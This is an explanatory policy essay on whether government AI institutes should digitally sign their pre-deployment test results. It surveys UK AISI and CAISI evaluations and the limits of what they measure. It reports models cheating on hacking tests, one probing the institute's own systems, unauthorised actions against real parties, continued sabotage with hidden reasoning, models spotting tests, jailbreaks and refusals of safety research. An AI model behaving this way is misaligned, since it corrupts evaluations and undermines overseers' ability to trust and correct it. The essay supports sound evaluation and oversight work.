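# Should government AI institutes sign their pre-deployment test results?

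## Signed test results and the two government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test the most capable AI models, often before the developer releases them. These pre-deployment tests are meant to measure, for instance, how much a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Developers take part voluntarily. By 5 May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (CAISI was the centre's name at the time).

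The public hears about only part of this work, through blog posts, reports and the system cards that developers publish with their models. As far as the public record shows, neither institute has issued a result as a signed statement that an outsider could authenticate and later hold the institute to. Suppose a developer announces that government testers examined its new model and found little to worry about. A hospital considering buying the model can look for a matching government web page, write to the institute, or take the developer's word.

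In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argued that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same complaint applies to the hospital's position. A signature would replace some of that faith with a check anyone can run, though how much depends on what a digital signature is.

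### How a digital signature works

The signer first computes a short fingerprint of the document, which cryptographers call a hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 ones and zeros. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a fingerprint.

The signer also has two mathematically related numbers, called keys, and publishes one (the public key) while keeping the other (the private key) secret. To sign a document, the signer combines its fingerprint with the private key to produce a new number, the signature, which accompanies the document. To check the signature, a reader computes the fingerprint of their copy, applies the public key to the signature, and sees whether the two results match.

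A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the document's fingerprint is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The reader raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. If somebody had altered the document so that its fingerprint became 5, the reader would still get 4 from the signature, and the mismatch would expose the change. With numbers this small, anyone can recover the private key, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the 7 follows from that. Real RSA keys use a number more than 600 digits long, which nobody has publicly split into its factors.

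A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact text. To conclude that the institute signed it, the reader needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the institute, and the institute needs to keep its private key secret. If both conditions hold, the institute cannot plausibly disown the text later, because nobody else could have produced the signature.

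A valid signature identifies the institute that issued a test result, but it does not show that the test was well designed or that the finding is true. A reader also cannot tell from one signed result how many others the institute did not publish, or whether the model on sale is the one it tested. Knowing who issued a result has some value, even when the work is sloppy, but it does not provide assurance about the model.

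### A web page, a measurement, a certificate and an approval

Discussions of government testing tend to conflate several kinds of official statement, which an example can help separate. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. In a hypothetical next step, the US centre gives the same test to an unreleased model, which also scores 67%.

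The centre could put the number on its website. The banner on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page, explains that the .gov address marks an official site and the padlock in the browser means a secure connection to it. That assurance applies only during the visit. A visitor cannot pass it to a colleague with a saved copy, and the site's owner can edit the text at any time. NIST published the page in June 2017 and last modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after a presidential order changed the federal government's term for AI. Such an update is legitimate, but a web editor could change a test score the same way. Independent archives keep old copies of many pages, but a reader who uses one has to trust the archive instead.

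A signed measurement statement would record that this version of the model, in this configuration, answered 67% of the 600 questions correctly on these dates. Anyone could check years later that a copy was genuine, wherever it came from. The centre would vouch for its own work without saying whether 67% is alarming.

The issuer of a certificate of conformity declares that a product meets a stated standard, so someone must first decide what score is acceptable, on which test, and with what safeguards switched on. UK AISI says explicitly that it does not certify models in this way. *Our First Year*, by its then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, states that the institute's tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

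An approval goes further still, because it is an official decision that the developer may release the model, and an official who can approve a release can also refuse it. Neither institute has that power under its voluntary testing. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentioned reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, later gave several agencies 60 days to act on the deployment of frontier models. But the testing framework that the White House finalised in August was voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

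These distinctions matter because a signature makes any document look more authoritative. A sales team could present a signed score of 67% as a certificate, and many buyers would not know the difference. That is a real argument against signing. But the institute can write the limits of the finding into the signed text, and nobody can remove them without invalidating the signature. A developer who paraphrases an unsigned result faces no such check.

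### The two institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ilott and Leung wrote a year later that its mission was to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. In that first year it evaluated 16 models and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It signed an agreement with its US counterpart in April 2024, and the two then ran several joint tests. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

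Its American counterpart has had three names. Axios traces the US AI Safety Institute to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described its purpose in March 2024 as reducing the risks of models and watermarking content so that people could tell synthetic content from real.

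On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed that month, and kept testing. But it now had a narrower list of dangers to look for (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) and a new job of arguing abroad against what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

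CAISI was most recently renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page for the centre gives no date for the change, but it happened between July 2026, when NIST pages still used CAISI, and 28 October, when FedScoop wrote of the "recently renamed" CAISSI. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's vocabulary, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Given the wording of the new title, the renaming most likely came with that order or soon after.

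The new term "Super Intelligence" did not widen the scope of the centre's work. The order gives it the definition that US law already uses for artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also closely resembles the one from June 2025. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and assesses American and foreign systems, including foreign ones that may contain backdoors.

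Under its remit, CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security and coordinates with other parts of the government, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. Its signature could therefore most naturally cover the unclassified work it leads, and would not represent the US government's full opinion of a model.

The name changes also create a small practical problem. Someone checking an old statement has to know that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI are the same body, so a signing scheme would need a public record linking each key to the institution under all its names.

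### How a test comes about

Testing starts with an agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs with the US institute in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what two parties intend to do and is usually not enforceable in court. A developer that dislikes the arrangement can stop cooperating, and the institute has to consider that before publishing anything unwelcome.

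Under the agreement, the developer gives the testers early access to a model, which may differ from the version later released to the public. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are useful because testers learn little about how much chemistry a model knows if it refuses to discuss nerve agents, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. But a score from such a version measures what the model can do without its protections, not how the finished product will respond to an ordinary customer. A signed statement that left out the configuration would therefore mislead people even if the score were accurate.

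Ilott and Leung describe testing with automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly, and red-teaming, in which experts on a particular threat probe the model through realistic scenarios. UK AISI also runs uplift studies, which resemble medical trials. Novices or computer science students attempt parts of a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure how much the AI improves their performance. The institute combines these methods because it considers no single test decisive. In the United States, evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements provide for testing in classified settings.

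Testers have good reason to keep some of their material private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, in effect learning the exam instead of the subject, and that Scale had therefore kept the DualChem data out of circulation. An outsider who has neither the questions nor the stripped-down model cannot repeat the test. This makes it more important to know exactly what the testers reported, but even with a signature, the reader would still be relying on the testers' competence.

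Results go back to the developer, which may change the model before release. In the United States, evaluators also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the centre convenes to work on AI and national security. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, prompt voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. In its announcement, NIST mentions no duty to report the findings to the public.

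## What the institutes and developers have published about the tests

Neither institute has a duty to report, so each decides what to tell the public. UK AISI writes mainly about American models, often by name and around the time of their release. The US centre has mostly written about Chinese models that were already publicly available. Developers use their system cards to publish some of the government findings that the institutes don't, and they choose how to present them.

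### UK AISI's publications

UK AISI published its first results in May 2024, on five publicly available models that it did not name. The institute had measured their abilities in hacking, in chemistry and biology, and as autonomous agents. It had also tested their safeguards and found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) worked. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, the institute's chair mentioned an earlier test of a frontier model before its release. The chair promised to share more "in due course" but did not name the model or give the result.

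By the end of 2024, the UK and US governments had each put their name to pre-deployment test results for at least two commercial models. UK AISI's index of its posts lists a joint report with the US AI Safety Institute on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 19 November, and another on OpenAI's o1, dated 18 December.

UK AISI then continued alone, and in November 2025 it described tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, to see whether a model would sabotage research into controlling its successors. In a technical report published in April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four models that worked as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. But the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with the safety research, which is a separate problem for a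 company that wants to use them for it.

The institute also published a Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), this was the institute's first public overview of how advanced AI was developing, and the government hoped it would build trust. An overview of trends is less useful to a hospital that wants to know about one model than it is to a minister. The detailed findings, according to the factsheet, go to developers, national security partners and foreign counterparts.

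Publication sped up in 2026. UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April, soon after Anthropic announced the model. It published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* on 27 April, and a post on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities within about a week after that. OpenAI included UK AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 in its own system card that spring. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new results for both models.

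A voluntary arrangement evidently allows some unfavourable results to be published, at least in Britain. Some of UK AISI's later publications were awkward for the companies that had let it test their models. In July it announced that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time, by taking a step that was out of scope or against the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gave the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations during one of its own routine tests, which was awkward for the institute too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) put the number of documented actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 19.

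### The US centre's publications

In September 2025 CAISI, the American institute, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their work.

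NIST says CAISI chose these models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI's next report, released in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released the month before. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but it solved only 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

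In May 2026 CAISI reported that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It calculated this with item response theory, a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed scores, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

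GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times DeepSeek's, because 10 to the power of 460/400 is roughly 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The eight-month figure comes from matching DeepSeek to an older American model with similar ability, in this case GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested a lag of only about two months. Some of the tests CAISI used are not public. CAISI stated that it had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results, which is good practice, but outsiders have only CAISI's word for it.

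CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of these documents, at 21 pages. CAISI found the model, from another Chinese company, roughly equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. In an appendix, CAISI explains that it downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran a compressed version on its own servers, because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to users. The appendix also lists how much text each model could process per task and which safeguards were off. A signed measurement statement would need about this much detail, so CAISI already knows how to write one.

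Most recently, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) opens with a list of findings in which Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the leading models, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. The institutes mention only near the end that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Both findings are correct, but the second is more worrying for a small company with weak defences.

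The table summarizes the record. It leaves out the Trends Report and the posts about cheating and the August incident because they were mostly about patterns across models or the tests themselves.

| Published | Model | Timing and version | Content and main numbers | Publisher | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five, unnamed | After release | Basic jailbreaks worked | UK AISI | No |
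| Nov. and Dec. 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded); o1 | Before release | One joint report on each model | UK AISI and US AI Safety Institute | No |
| Nov. 2025, Apr. 2026 | Claude models including Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 as a pre-release snapshot | No confirmed sabotage; frequent refusals by two models | UK AISI; Souly and colleagues | No |
| Apr. 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Before release; no version identifier | 73% on expert hacking tasks; company network solved in 3 of 10 attempts | UK AISI | No |
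| Apr. 2026 | Mythos Preview; Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release snapshots | Continued existing sabotage in 7% and 0% of cases | UK AISI | No |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Before release; "representative launch checkpoint" | Company network solved in 1 of 10 attempts | UK AISI; figures from OpenAI | No |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview; GPT-5.5 | "Newer checkpoint" of Mythos Preview | Company network solved in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts | UK AISI | No |
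| Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Posted 25 days after the system card | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | UK AISI | No |
| Sept. 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | After release | 94% compliance under jailbreak, against 8% for US models | NIST | No |
| Dec. 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | After release | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | CAISI | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | After release | About eight months behind | CAISI | No |
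| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | After release; compressed public version | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview | CAISI | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | After release, before the planned release of its weights | Company network solved in 1 of 10 attempts | UK AISI and CAISI | No |

### The evaluations without a report

NIST wrote that the US centre had "completed" more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, but some accounts describe them as published. By that date, five American or joint reports were public, covering seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the three DeepSeek models of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If all seven count towards the total, more than 30 evaluations have no public report of their own.

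The true number is probably higher. NIST gave the figure of 40 directly after describing the centre's agreements with frontier developers, and wrote of "such evaluations". If it meant only tests under those agreements, only the two reports from 2024 count towards the 40, and the reports on Chinese models do not. NIST also did not explain whether testing one model for both hacking and biology counts once or twice. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the testing has been made public, though it is clearly small.

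Every model assessment in the record since the centre became CAISI is of a released Chinese model. American models appear only for comparison, with their scores in an appendix. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives CAISI's scores for Claude Mythos Preview on nine benchmarks, even though Anthropic had decided not to make that model generally available. CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests.

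Secrecy and access each explain part of this. CAISI can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and the Action Plan directs it to publish on Chinese ones. It gets unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. A signature adds least to the reports CAISI publishes, because outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on public weights and catch a mistake. It would add more to results on unreleased models, which nobody else can reproduce, but CAISI does not publish those.

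Federal buyers may fare better than the hospital. NIST lists among the centre's activities an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview in two accounts

The public can sometimes check a developer's account of a government finding against the institute's own published version. Claude Mythos Preview is the best example. In its *System Card* of 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups "including government organizations". It named some private testers, such as METR and Andon Labs, but did not name any in the passages on outside tests of hacking and sabotage.

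The details nevertheless point to UK AISI. Both texts describe the first model to complete a private simulation of an attack on a company network, and the same model's failure on a second simulation with industrial equipment. Set side by side, the two accounts of the hacking tests differ in these ways:

| Point | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Named | "External partners" |
| Version | No identifier | "Early snapshot", no identifier |
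| Expert hacking tasks | 73% success | No figure |
| Company network | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Solved; no success rate |
| Time a human expert would need | 20 hours | Over 10 hours |
| Industrial network | Failed, after getting stuck on the ordinary IT parts | Failed |
| Escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off test computer) | No result | Could use known flaws; found no new ones in a well-configured sandbox |
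| Attacker's starting point | Already inside the network | Not mentioned |

Anthropic kept the most important conclusion, that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own. It also kept the warnings that the simulations lacked defences found on many real networks and that the model would probably do better with a larger computing budget.

Anthropic's account left out the numbers readers would need to judge how worrying the results were. "Solved" could mean one success in ten or ten in ten. "Over 10 hours" is true of a task that takes 20, but it makes the achievement sound about half as large. Anthropic also left out UK AISI's caution that the failure on the industrial network did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems, because the model had got stuck before reaching them. Instead, it treated the failure as a limit on how much the model had improved.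 The next month, UK AISI reported that a newer snapshot had completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10.

Some omissions did not flatter the developer. Anthropic's conclusion sounds more alarming than UK AISI's because it leaves out the institute's condition that the attacker already had access to the network, which is often hard to get in a real attack. The sandbox results appear only in the system card, so someone who read just the government's account would have missed them.

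Anthropic published more of the sabotage test results than UK AISI did. UK AISI placed models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company and found no spontaneous sabotage. In a second test, it gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether the model would continue. Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3%. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match what it told the user. Anthropic published all of these figures, along with a rate of 12% for an earlier snapshot, which UK AISI left out of its post.

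Anthropic was again more exact than UK AISI about whether models could tell these tests from real use. UK AISI wrote in its post that all the models could do so "reliably" when asked. Anthropic's system card lists Mythos Preview's accuracy as 78% in one experiment and 74% in another. But the card uses a milder word for what the model did in the same tests, "compromising" research, where UK AISI wrote of "sabotage" throughout. Either party may have chosen the milder word, since the institute could have supplied or approved the card's text.

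Each text contains findings that the other lacks, so this comparison does not support the idea that an honest tester reports everything and a company weakens the findings. The public has no single agreed record of the results to check both texts against.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published more of UK AISI's findings than Anthropic had. In its system card for GPT-5.5, it named the institute and gave figures with margins of error. The model succeeded on expert-level hacking tasks 66.7% of the time with a single attempt, give or take 15.9 points, and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It completed the company network test in one of ten attempts, a rate that Kimi K3 matched in July. OpenAI also included the institute's condition that the attacker was already inside the network.

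OpenAI's system card also reported a failure of the company's own safeguards. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration error in the version it received. No government tester had confirmed that the changes fixed the problem, and a signature on the original finding could not have confirmed it either.

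According to UK AISI's index, the institute's own post on GPT-5.5 described it as the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks, which fits OpenAI's account. Later in May, however, UK AISI gave a different success rate for GPT-5.5 on the company network, 3 in 10. It said it had tested a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, but offered no such explanation for GPT-5.5. The institute may have rerun the test, changed the set-up or received another version. With only ten attempts, luck could also account for the difference. Anyone who quotes "the UK government's result" for GPT-5.5 could therefore mean either figure, and a signed statement with a date, a version and a test configuration would at least make clear which.

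The American findings in the same system card contain no scores. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found GPT-5.5 better than earlier GPT models on two kinds of hacking test, and that its experts saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex in several tasks. On biology, CAISI had found no broad increase in dangerous capability relative to a version of GPT-5 without refusals. OpenAI had released several newer models by then, and the card does not give CAISI's reason for choosing GPT-5. CAISI has not published its own report on these tests, but around the time of the launch it did publish a score of 71% for GPT-5.5 on one set of hacking challenges, in its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

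In the more recent system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the model resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI based this claim on its own tests and on outside ones. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks plant harmful code in something that other software depends on. The two findings are compatible, because the first concerns users who try to misuse the model and the second concerns what the model does unprompted. But a customer who made a decision in the first three weeks after the system card's release could not have read UK AISI's post.

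### Disclaimers, authors and dates

UK AISI's general disclaimer, which dates from its first year, is that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Ilott and Leung added that the institute could not publish all its results because they often contained sensitive material. The disclaimer does not obviously rule out signing a measurement, and the institute already publishes measurements under its own name.

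The individual reports contain narrower warnings. UK AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. CAISI used "probably" for most of its overall judgements about GLM-5.2, and warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. Developers and journalists tend to leave out such qualifications first because they are dull to read.

Whether a document names individual authors depends on its type. The GLM-5.2 report credits only CAISI and NIST, and UK AISI likewise publishes its general posts on hacking under the institute's name. UK AISI's research papers do list people. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the full report on the Mythos Preview sabotage tests, lists five, including Kirk and Souly. Readers can write to the people listed, but anyone could copy the five names onto an altered file.

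Dates and scores in the published reports can be inconsistent. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July 2026 on its cover, the day CAISI finished the assessment according to CAISI (2026), which announced it on 17 July. However, the report gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone must have edited the text after the cover date. That change is harmless, but a score also differs between reports. In the GLM-5.2 report, the model got 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, but it got 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment published six days later. UK AISI and CAISI do not explain the difference, which may come from a different set-up or scoring rule.

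NIST marks its web reports with the date of the latest update. It updated the Kimi K2 Thinking report four weeks after release and the Kimi K3 assessment nearly three weeks after release, but did not list the changes to either. Anthropic handled this better with its Mythos Preview system card. The day after releasing the card, it added a list of corrections on the second page. These included fixing a quotation attributed to the wrong model and revising the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report.

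## How far the test results can be relied on

Better record-keeping would prevent a misdated report or an unexplained change of score, but it would not make the measurements accurate. The testers have studied several measurement errors, some of which make a model look more capable than it is and others less capable. An institute that signs a result has to defend it for years, so it needs to know which claims its evidence supports.

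### What ten attempts can show

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate, p, is the share of attempts that would succeed if the institutes repeated the test indefinitely under the same conditions. The chance of failing all ten attempts is (1 − p)^10, and the chance of succeeding exactly once is 10p(1 − p)^9.

A 95% interval contains the values of p that fit the observed result reasonably well. In the standard exact method, the lower end is the value of p at which one or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives about 0.3%. The upper end is the value at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025 gives about 44.5%.

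The true success rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 44.5%. Someone who made ten fresh attempts would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one success at the bottom of that range, and over 99% at the top.

The institutes could therefore sign this sentence: "Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts under the stated conditions, which is consistent with a success rate between 0.3% and 45%." They could also sign a statement that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, since one genuine success proves it, but not that it succeeds "rarely". These counts also don't show that Kimi K3 is worse than GPT-5.5, which later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, a result consistent with a success rate between 7% and 65%. The average number of steps completed uses more of the data, so it is a better basis for the institutes' view that Kimi K3 is well behind the leading models.

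Failures are even harder to interpret. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 31%. Testers would need to see 368 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%.

All of this assumes that the attempts were independent and that each recorded success was real.

### Models that cheat

The second assumption is not always safe. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined hacking tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Cheating here means breaking the task's rules or going outside its scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. A second AI system read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The researchers checked this system against cases they had found by hand, but it may still miss some, so the true rates of cheating could be higher.

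The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the machine running the test. In one case, the institute had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model kept trying. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

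These figures count attempts, most of which may have achieved nothing, whereas the American centre, CAISI, counted successes. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that spoils the measurement. They used an AI tool to search CAISI's old test logs. Cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% of the logs for CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws.

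For example, in one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server random data until the server stopped responding, according to CAISI's full write-up. The automatic scorer checked only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success. CAISI's staff confirmed each successful case by hand, but they warn that the tool may have missed others.

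Even a low rate of cheating can distort a comparison if only some models do it. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 copied answers from the internet three times and o3 once, and that no other model succeeded that way. Across all its benchmarks, every successful cheat that CAISI attributes to a named model was by an American model. If CAISI had not checked for cheating, its published comparisons of American and Chinese models would therefore have slightly favored the American ones.

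Testers cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. When UK AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not mentioned it in their written reasoning either. The institute therefore has people read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. The institute could sign that statement, but not the broader claim that no cheating took place. It would also have to say whether "cheating" includes failed attempts, because a model could try to cheat in 14% of its runs and never succeed.

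### The effect of a computing budget

Successful cheating makes a score too high, while a small computing budget makes it too low. Testers usually limit computing by capping how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model may use on each task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with caps ranging from low to high and recorded how the results changed.

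One of their measures was the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes four times out of five. On hacking tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain, because in May the longest task in UK AISI's suite would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks were of eight hours or more. Unless the institute has since added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation.

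The general pattern does not depend on that estimate. Models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when given a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and none completed the simulated company network with less than 30 million. Tasks that take people longer need more tokens, from thousands for a minute of human work to millions for an hour, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that multiplying the budget by a given factor brought roughly the same gain each time, with no sign of levelling off.

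An attacker could easily afford to use more tokens than some tests allow. In an earlier UK AISI experiment with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

There are good reasons for a low cap. UK AISI keeps the 2.5 million-token limit in one series of tests so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. But a reader who sees the score without the cap will underestimate the model. If performance was still rising when the tokens ran out, the score is a lower bound, and the institute should describe it as one in the signed text.

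Testers can draw firmer conclusions about a model's limits when its computing budget is large enough that adding more wouldn't improve its results than when the budget is capped arbitrarily. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute is now trying to work out how large the budget must be for its other tests.

### Models that suspect a test

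A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, drew on the institute's pre-deployment tests. In one of these, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

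It is easy to read too much into the 96% figure, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it, or may believe it and behave no differently. Suspicion does little harm to tests of ability unless the model deliberately underperforms. A learner driver who never learned to park cannot do so just because she knows an examiner is in the car. Suspicion does more harm to tests of conduct, because good behaviour in front of an examiner is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

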